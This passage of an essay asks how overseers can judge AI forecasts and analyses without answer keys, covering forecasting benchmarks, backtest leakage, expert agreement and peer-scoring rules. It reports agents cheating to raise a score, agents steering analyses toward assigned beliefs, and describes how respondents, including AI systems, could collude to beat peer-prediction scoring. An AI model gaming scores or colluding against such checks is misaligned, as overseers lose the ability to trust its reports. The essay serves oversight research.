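For each comparison with forecasting bots, Metaculus recruits ten professional forecasters and hides their forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question. Their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. A forecaster would gain roughly 0.26 points on a question by assigning the actual outcome a probability of 70.2% instead of 70%. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

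Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) that they had come close.

### Disputes about the comparison

*Not So Fast* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. The superforecasters barely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier trials had found that teams do better than individuals. The baseline is also small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Those 57 count as much towards their overall score as 521 questions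 from public statistics.

The difficulty adjustment measures each side against the market of its day instead of comparing 2024 scores directly with 2026 scores. The superforecasters beat the market on their 57 questions, with a Brier score of 0.0830 against 0.1003. If markets have become more accurate since then, beating them by the same margin takes more skill today. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

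Metaculus answers Good Judgment's complaint better. Its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season, have three days per question, and can read and discuss each other's forecasts. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in earlier tournaments, but it wrote before Metaculus published the spring and summer results. Even against current human opponents, the gap is close to zero.

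A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. The mismatch matters less now that leading systems such as Cassi's combine several models.

A second dispute concerns the number of entries. If enough forecasters with no special skill enter a contest, a few will do very well by chance. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus defends these two results on the grounds that other people had singled out both forecasters before the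 analysis. This defence is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for doing well on many of the same questions. Testing the forecasters on new questions would give better evidence.

The third dispute is about copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the deadline, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated how high a score copying could earn on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

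| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the leaderboard's entries score no better than someone who copied the price shown. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Copying alone can't account for the top two scores, since someone who copied even the newer price would get only 72.3.

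The baseline models are more worrying for an overseer. They look fairly competent when they are given the market price but do little better than chance without it. Copying the price produces a reasonable forecast, but the overseer could have looked the price up. The claims that most need oversight usually have no market, so an overseer should ask for the system's record on questions it forecast without seeing a market price.

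### How many questions it takes

The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either the bots or the professionals could be ahead by as much as six points. The result doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but it rules out a lead like the 20 points of 2025.

Luck matters more in these contests than most people expect. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows that events have a 50% chance with one who is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better Brier score over 100 questions and about 2% over 400.

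The number of questions needed depends on the true average gap $d$ between two forecasters and on $s$, the standard deviation of the gap from one question to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$N \approx 7.85 \times \frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

independent questions. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, then $s$ for the Brier score is at most about 0.1. A true gap of 0.02 would then take about 200 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, did a similar calculation for AI agents competing with market prices and arrived at 350.

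For Metaculus, $s$ follows from the published confidence intervals. It was about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 18 points in the spring 2026 tournament. The last row of the table assumes the same spread in summer as in spring.

| Comparison | True gap per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters who typically differ by 0.1 | 0.02 (Brier) | About 200 |
| The same | 0.01 (Brier) | About 800 |
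| AI agent against market price, from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | 0.02 (Brier) | About 350 |
| The same | 0.01 (Brier) | About 1,400 |
| Bots against professionals, second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 points | About 35 |
| Bots against professionals, spring 2026 | 1.25 points | About 1,650 |
| Bots against professionals, summer 2026 | 0.26 points | About 38,000 |

Metaculus had 93 questions in the 2025 comparison, which was more than enough to confirm a gap that size, but its 99 questions in the spring were far too few to confirm a lead of 1.25 points. At about 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, confirming a lead of 0.26 points would take over a century, though an overseer has little reason to care about such a small difference.

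Detecting gaps of 0.01 in Brier score is more realistic. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes software that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions. In a manual check of 100 of them, three were too flawed to score. With samples of that size, the shortage of questions is no longer the main obstacle to judging forecasts about everyday news, but it remains an obstacle for the rare events that governments and banks most want to foresee.

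### Recessions and revised figures

An overseer who plans to rely on a system's recession forecasts would like to see its record on recessions, but the United States had only eleven between 1950 and 2020. A forecaster who put the chance of a new recession at 15% every year would have been well calibrated over that period without ever warning that one was coming.

Human experts haven't set a high standard. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found in a 2001 study that professional forecasters had predicted a year ahead only two of about 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s. Forecasters can have a good record on GDP growth in ordinary years and still fail to predict a recession.

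Recorded outcomes can also change, because statistical offices revise their figures. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the economy will grow next quarter. The first estimate shows growth of 0.1%, for a Brier score of 0.04. A year later, the office revises the figure to −0.1%, and the score becomes 0.64. ForecastBench rescores such questions with the latest data, which brings the scores closer to the truth, although a policymaker would have had to act on the first estimate.

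How well forecasting models compare with professional economists depends heavily on the period. *LGB+* (2026) tested statistical and machine-learning models on six US indicators and compared them with the Survey of Professional Forecasters on five. Most models that did well before COVID struggled afterwards, and vice versa. The professionals had an advantage when policy shifted, because they could use judgement and current information that the models lacked. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) found that a neural network predicted the rise in inflation that began in 2021 much more accurately than the professionals, but the professionals predicted the fall better. Neither result concerns a chatbot-style language model, and a single rise and fall in inflation can't show which method will do better next time.

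The *Financial Times* tested a more general AI forecasting system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the system only matched the market and, according to its written reasoning for April 2026, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100% before the September 2025 decision, while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but on one decision a 100% forecast beats a 92% forecast by less than 0.01 in Brier score. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions.

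### Testing a model on the past

Researchers could get far more data from a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if their outcomes were still unknown. Economists routinely backtest statistical models, which they can refit using only the data available at each date. But a language model's training data usually includes the outcomes, and retraining the model for every date would cost too much.

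*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) shows how hard this leakage is to see. One prompt supplies US growth, inflation and interest rates for spring 2005, forbids using any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the Federal Reserve's rate in May 2006. The model Kimi K2 answered 5.0%, which was the actual rate in mid-May 2006, and justified it with patterns from the 1990s. A reader can't tell from this explanation whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

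The first test keeps the statistics and the 2002 cutoff but changes "today" to a date long after the model's release. A model that obeyed the cutoff would give the same range of forecasts for both dates, because the information it may use hasn't changed. The second test moves the cutoff to the original forecast date. It checks whether the model benefits from background knowledge, such as news and policy debates, that it has about 2005 but won't have about next year. None of the models passed either test.

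Telling a model to forget outcomes it knows doesn't seem to work well in general. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes. It also casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched top forecasters in backtests. One system narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 old questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952, but only after a statistical recalibration that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. The result didn't hold on other questions.

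Some researchers try to measure the leakage instead. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to have learned each company's results in training, then looks for signs that this affects its forecasts. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 on the period after GPT-3.5's training data ended, when only GPT-4o could have memorised the answers. It also builds a currency portfolio using only what the model has memorised, as a benchmark for the gains that memorisation alone could produce.

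*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) studies the failure to predict the 2021 inflation by giving a model personas with different historical experience and comparing their forecasts. If leaked knowledge of 2021 helps every persona equally, it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one forecast from another. It won't cancel if a persona description that mentions the 1970s also brings out more of that knowledge. Even if the method works, it measures the difference between personas, not how accurate the model would have been without the leak.

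Waiting for new data avoids the problem, but Eliseev and Seleznev point out that too few economic figures have come out since the release of current models. One country's quarterly GDP resolves four questions a year, so collecting 350 would take almost 90 years. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because the same shock often hits many of them at once. If the score gaps between two forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$ across $n$ countries, those countries provide only as much information as

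$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 20 countries and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Monthly figures such as inflation and unemployment build up a record faster, but several calm years can add hundreds of scored forecasts without a single downturn.

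## Relying on the agreement of experts

A central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates can't wait for years of forecasts to be scored, so at the Bank of England nine people vote on it. Appeal judges settle points of law in much the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, bases its confidence in a finding partly on how far the scientific work agrees.

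An overseer with an AI-written memo on housing subsidies could ask several housing economists whether they believe it. Economists can catch problems that a consistency check can't, such as a memo that leaves out the option of building more homes.

### Why a majority can beat its members

The mathematical case for asking several people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose judges vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each judge is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. Condorcet showed that the majority is then more likely to be right than a single judge, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. For 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

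$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.753.$$

With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less reliable if each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 judges is right about 25% of the time.

The size of the majority matters too. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each vote from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5, and opposing votes cancel. An 8–3 vote gives the winning answer an 88% chance of being right. A 6–5 vote gives it a 60% chance, the same as a single judge's vote.

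The claims in a policy memo fit these assumptions badly. "Rents will rise by 4%" isn't a yes-or-no question, and people may never agree on what would make a country "safer" in 2060. The assumptions also require judges to report what they really think. Economists who have read the same papers may make the same mistakes, so their extra votes would count for less. The most problematic assumption is that each judge is right more than half the time. Overseers would need a record of scored answers to similar questions to check this, and they usually turn to experts because they have no such record.

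The University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of prominent economists and publishes each answer under the economist's name. In February 2012, it asked about 40 of them whether limits on rent increases in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. In response, 81% disagreed and 2% agreed. If each economist were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a margin of 30 votes would put the odds that the majority was right at nearly 200,000 to one. Hardly anyone should be that confident in a claim about rents.

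The panel seems to have been right about supply in San Francisco. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian reported in 2019 on a 1994 law that extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. They compared these with similar buildings that were slightly too new to be covered. Landlords of the newly covered buildings reduced the supply of rental housing by 15%, although existing tenants benefited because they could afford to stay. The law's cutoff date happened to provide a comparison group, which most policy questions lack.

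### Choosing between experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) what a layperson can do when two experts disagree. Laypeople lack the expertise to settle the matter directly, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the arguments each expert offers, how many other experts take each side, how those who assess experts rate the two (including their qualifications), each expert's interests and biases, and each expert's past record.

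Suppose one economist tells the overseer that the subsidy will raise rents by 4% and another says 20%. The overseer might learn that the second economist works for a landlords' association, or that the first has a better record on rents. Goldman thinks a past record may be the best evidence available to a layperson, but a record helps the overseer judge forecasts of next year's rents, not estimates of the subsidy's effect.

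Laypeople often can't judge an expert's premises, but they can notice who answers objections and who avoids them. Goldman treats answering objections as an indirect sign of expertise. It is a weaker sign in a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection.

Psychologists have also studied when experts' intuitions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman became known for documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their views and found that they largely agreed. Both would trust an intuition if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes spot an infection before blood tests do, but long-range political forecasters have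 no comparable way to learn. Kahneman and Klein also warn against relying on an expert's confidence, because people tend to feel sure of a story when it is coherent.

Economic forecasting comes closest of the four domains to meeting these conditions. Growth and inflation figures are published regularly, though recessions are too rare to give forecasters much practice. Policy analysts never see what would have happened under a different policy, so an analyst could work for thirty years without learning the size of a single effect. Strategists advising on 2060 have neither a regular environment nor timely feedback.

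Theoretical physicists get quick feedback on whether a calculation works, so their intuition about that is probably good. They get no feedback on whether space comes in discrete units, so there is less reason to trust their intuition on that question. But experts without such feedback can still reason carefully from evidence.

### Giving many analysts the same data

Careful reasoning from the same evidence doesn't guarantee agreement either. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

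Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The teams' results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. About 58% of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The modelling choices the organisers recorded explained little of the variation.

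Studies like these take a lot of labour. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, estimate that one finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years. They ran a similar study with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. The agents analysed ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the American stock market and tested six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed.

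The middle half of the agents' estimates for volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, almost entirely because some agents counted shares and others counted dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a percentage point. An overseer can remove most of the disagreement by saying which kind of volume they care about, but they won't know there was a choice if they see only one report.

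Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents closer together. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. It shrank sharply only after the agents read the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. This is a good reason to collect experts' answers before they see each other's, since later agreement may only show who was persuasive or well regarded.

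Analysts can also reach the conclusion they started with. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the immigration data and a short paragraph describing either pro- or anti-immigration beliefs. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups still reported opposing effects on average, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with the same opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and welfare attitudes.

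Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, but they diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. For example, when an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got similar negative estimates, the anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and added controls.

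Bertran and colleagues found only modest differences between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told it was implausible. Telling agents to look for support had a large effect. Across three datasets, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher for the most confirmation-seeking agents than for the most sceptical. Beliefs alone had more effect in the immigration experiment, possibly because the search there was longer.

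Expert review mostly didn't catch this. Miao and colleagues had three reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training look at each of 40 analyses, drawn from both sides of four topics. For 31 of them, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. Agreement among reviewers was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a panel could approve two analyses that reach opposite conclusions and be right that neither contains a serious mistake.

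Miao and colleagues propose comparing each result with the range that other defensible analyses would give. Their m-value is the chance that another reasonable way of analysing the data would have given a result at least as extreme as the published one. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, which could be a sign of selective reporting. But AI agents supplied the range, and Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored fewer approaches than human teams do. Some human results may look extreme only because the agents didn't try the analyses that produced them.

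### Using experts as the answer key

AI researchers often use expert opinion to score models on questions that have no other answer key. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests whether models can judge 1,099 machine-learning proposals, with the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave the original papers as the answer key. Such scores are noisy. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees in 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

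In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build a better answer key for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

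| Agreement with the other pair, by stated confidence | Weak | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. It helped only among researchers who said they were strongly confident, and their 68% agreement rate comes from just 65 comparisons. Agreement was similar, at 64%, across 914 comparisons between proposals written for different prompts.

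Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Talking can fix such problems. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. An experiment might eventually settle the factual disagreements, but not how much novelty should count.

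For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from luck.

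The lowest-scoring model matched about 41% of the labels, which is also within the range expected from chance. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting. Of the five models that Baig and colleagues tested this way, only Fable 5 improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring each one separately.

A reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their answers and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Since a proposed project might take four months, giving the experts more time might well produce better labels.

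### A worse model or mistaken experts

A model can match experts poorly because it has bad judgement or because the experts do. Some simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. If the experts' labels are right with probability $a$, the model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, the model will match the labels at a rate of

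$$am + (1-a)(1-m).$$

Two independent experts who are each right 87% of the time would agree on about 77% of pairs, the same rate as in the benchmark. A perfect model would score 87% against labels of that accuracy. A model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time, so it really would be a worse judge than the experts.

But suppose the experts share a mistaken idea about what makes research useful. They could still agree with each other 77% of the time while only 60% of their labels were right. A perfect model would then score 60%, the same as Fable 5. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human researchers share systematic biases, and the agreement figures alone can't rule out such a shared mistake.

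Low agreement doesn't prove that experts are useless either. Any two of Condorcet's judges, each right 60% of the time, would agree on only 52% of questions, yet a majority of 11 would be right 75% of the time. The researchers' initial agreement of 53% is consistent with judges like these, but also with guessing.

The models' answers suggest that much of the fault lies with the models. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, though the order shouldn't affect a good judge's choice. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had been written for the same prompt.

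Other studies have found similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. If AI systems were seeing opportunities that people had missed, expert reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from AI should have rated its most unusual ideas highly, but they rated those ideas lowest. However, the reviewers work in the same fields as those researchers, so they may have missed the same opportunities.

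In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose and rank 415 small experiments, which a separate system then tried to carry out. The agents' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks did, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than taking the first experiment on each agent's list. AI models did the final judging, so human experts' biases can't fully explain this result.

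Models can learn, at least partly, to match expert judgments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that leading reward models, which score outputs for use in training, were close to chance at predicting how scientists would rate the novelty, feasibility and probability of ideas. A model trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% for novelty in biology. The trained models agreed with the scientists' ratings more than the scientists agreed with each other. They may have learned to recognize good research, or only to predict what scientists tend to like.

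Carrying out the research is a better test, though a slow one. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For a follow-up, the same team recruited 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out either an AI idea or a human one. When other experts reviewed the results, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The first experts had overrated the AI ideas and could not have known this from the proposals alone.

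Experts can misjudge in the other direction. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents repeatedly proposed and tested training methods. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on tests they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

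The comparison was uneven, because the agents could keep improving their methods against the benchmarks, while the 20% is an average over ideas that people had proposed. Still, it shows that AI systems can find better solutions than experienced researchers suggest, at least when a test can reward them for it. If the only test had been those researchers' opinions of the methods, some of the best might have scored badly.

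Measurable targets have their own problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that in three similar projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and the scores often did not measure what the task was meant to achieve. Researchers who read the agents' long, jargon-filled logs often misunderstood what had happened.

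## Scoring answers when there is no answer key

Suppose a government asks ten housing economists how much a subsidy will raise rents. Nobody can check the answers, so an economist who gives a careless or politically convenient figure faces no penalty. Supporters of peer scoring think the government can still reward careful, honest answers by comparing each economist's answer with the others'.

In 1936, John Maynard Keynes described an imaginary newspaper contest in which readers win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest, so they all guess at each other's guesses. Economists and psychologists have since looked for rules that score people against each other's answers but reward them most for giving their honest opinion.

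### Predicting another team's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can pay them as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about 2100 or a policy that no government will adopt.

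A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question well has good reason to research it too, but a situation where everyone makes little effort can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number, only the 500 million equilibrium remains.

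In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for bonuses based on how close their forecasts were to the real outcomes, and another for bonuses based on how close they were to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table gives each group's median error, standardised against the control group. Lower numbers are better.

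| Group | Error of best guesses | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, the two scoring methods were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40). When each forecaster's high and low estimates were also included, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse (p = 0.03) and produced about two thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring. So the incentive seems to make people try. But these questions resolved within four weeks and had plenty of public data, so the panel was unlikely to be badly wrong.

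In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues ran a harder test. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The two teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved that year had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000.

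Later research supports some of the ranking. A European study also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones.

The forecasts of total deaths were easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Both teams had used published epidemiological models, so their agreement about the policies is weak evidence that those models were right.

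Reciprocal scoring can also punish a forecaster for knowing something that the others don't. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care somewhat about the truth and somewhat about the prize. The best forecast to submit is then

$$f = \frac{\alpha \times \text{own estimate} + \pi \times \text{expected forecast of the others}}{\alpha + \pi},$$

where $\alpha$ is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and $\pi$ is the size of the prize. If the forecaster has no reason to think the others will see things differently, the two estimates coincide and honesty is best. But suppose an economist has unpublished data pointing to a 20% rise in rents and expects the other team to say 4%. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\pi$ is 9, the economist should report 5.6%. A bigger prize would make the economist work harder, but it would also pull the report closer to 4%.

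Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This reasoning works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but I doubt it works for an assumption that every economist learned as a student, because then the chances aren't independent.

In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted to sometimes giving answers that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

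Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores a silver standard, below the gold standard of real outcomes. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a request to predict the other team's median, so that forecasters get feedback in days instead of decades. They would trust these scores only where statistical evidence shows they are useful, for example because they predict outcomes that can be checked.

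### Answers that are more common than expected

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a different scheme in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. In its simplest form, the score of a respondent who chooses answer $k$ is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

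Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is the respondent's own prediction for answer $j$. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second term, which is never above zero, penalises respondents for misjudging the shares.

Suppose 100 economists say whether the subsidy will raise rents by more than 10%. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 35% will say yes. Sixty say no, and each of them predicts that 20% will say yes.

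| | Economists who said yes | Economists who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Group's prediction of that share | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Score for the answer | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 0.46 | −0.31 |

The minority wins because "yes" was more common than the group expected. Economists who said "no" would have scored better by lying, but they couldn't have known this when they answered. People tend, reasonably, to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "no" therefore expects "no" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and expects to score best by saying it. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if the group is very large, everyone has the same prior beliefs, and people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else.

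The same idea can be used to choose an answer as well as reward it. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the vote most exceeds the share people predicted. If a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people will say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg usually know that the mistake is common, so they also predict many yes votes. "No" then gets more votes than predicted, and the rule picks it even if most people said yes.

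Choosing the surprisingly popular answer works only if some people know both the right answer and the popular mistake. If every economist has learned the same wrong theory of rents, the right answer has no supporters and can't be surprisingly popular.

### Using one answer to predict another

In peer prediction, respondents give only their own answers, and the scorer works out what each answer implies about the others. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser set out the method in 2005. Suppose two economists study different cities and each finds evidence of either a high or a low effect on rents. An economist who finds a high effect thinks there is a 70% chance that the other found a high effect too. One who finds a low effect thinks there is a 40% chance that the other found a high one. The scorer knows these numbers, turns each economist's report into a forecast of the other's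 report, and gives that forecast a Brier score.

If an economist finds a high effect and reports it, the scorer enters a forecast of 70%. Assuming the other economist is honest, the expected Brier score is 0.21. Falsely reporting a low effect would make the forecast 40% and raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. An economist who finds a low effect expects a score of 0.24 from reporting honestly and 0.33 from lying.

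Truth-telling is an equilibrium here because the other economist is honest, different findings imply different forecasts, and the scorer knows which forecast goes with which finding. If both findings implied the same forecast, lying would not lower an economist's score.

But suppose both economists say "high" whatever they find. Each report of "high" counts as a 70% forecast that the other economist will say "high", which is now certain, so the Brier score is 0.09. This is also an equilibrium, and both economists score better than they would by being honest.

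Later versions remove this reward by subtracting what the scorer could have predicted without the report:

$$\ln P(\text{other's answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \ln P(\text{other's answer}).$$

If everyone always says "high", both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero. Honest reports in the example score about 0.045 on average, but the economists would score just as well if they all swapped "high" and "low", because the swapped reports are equally informative about each other.

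Collusion can score much higher than honesty. Suppose each party proposes half of the subsidies, and the economists agree to say "high" when one party proposed the subsidy and "low" when the other did. If the scorer estimates the probabilities from their past reports, each answer predicts the other perfectly and earns 0.69, about fifteen times as much as an honest answer. The usual proofs rule this out by assuming that respondents have nothing in common to coordinate on except their evidence about the question, but AI systems also have a great deal else in common.

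### What rewards could achieve in principle

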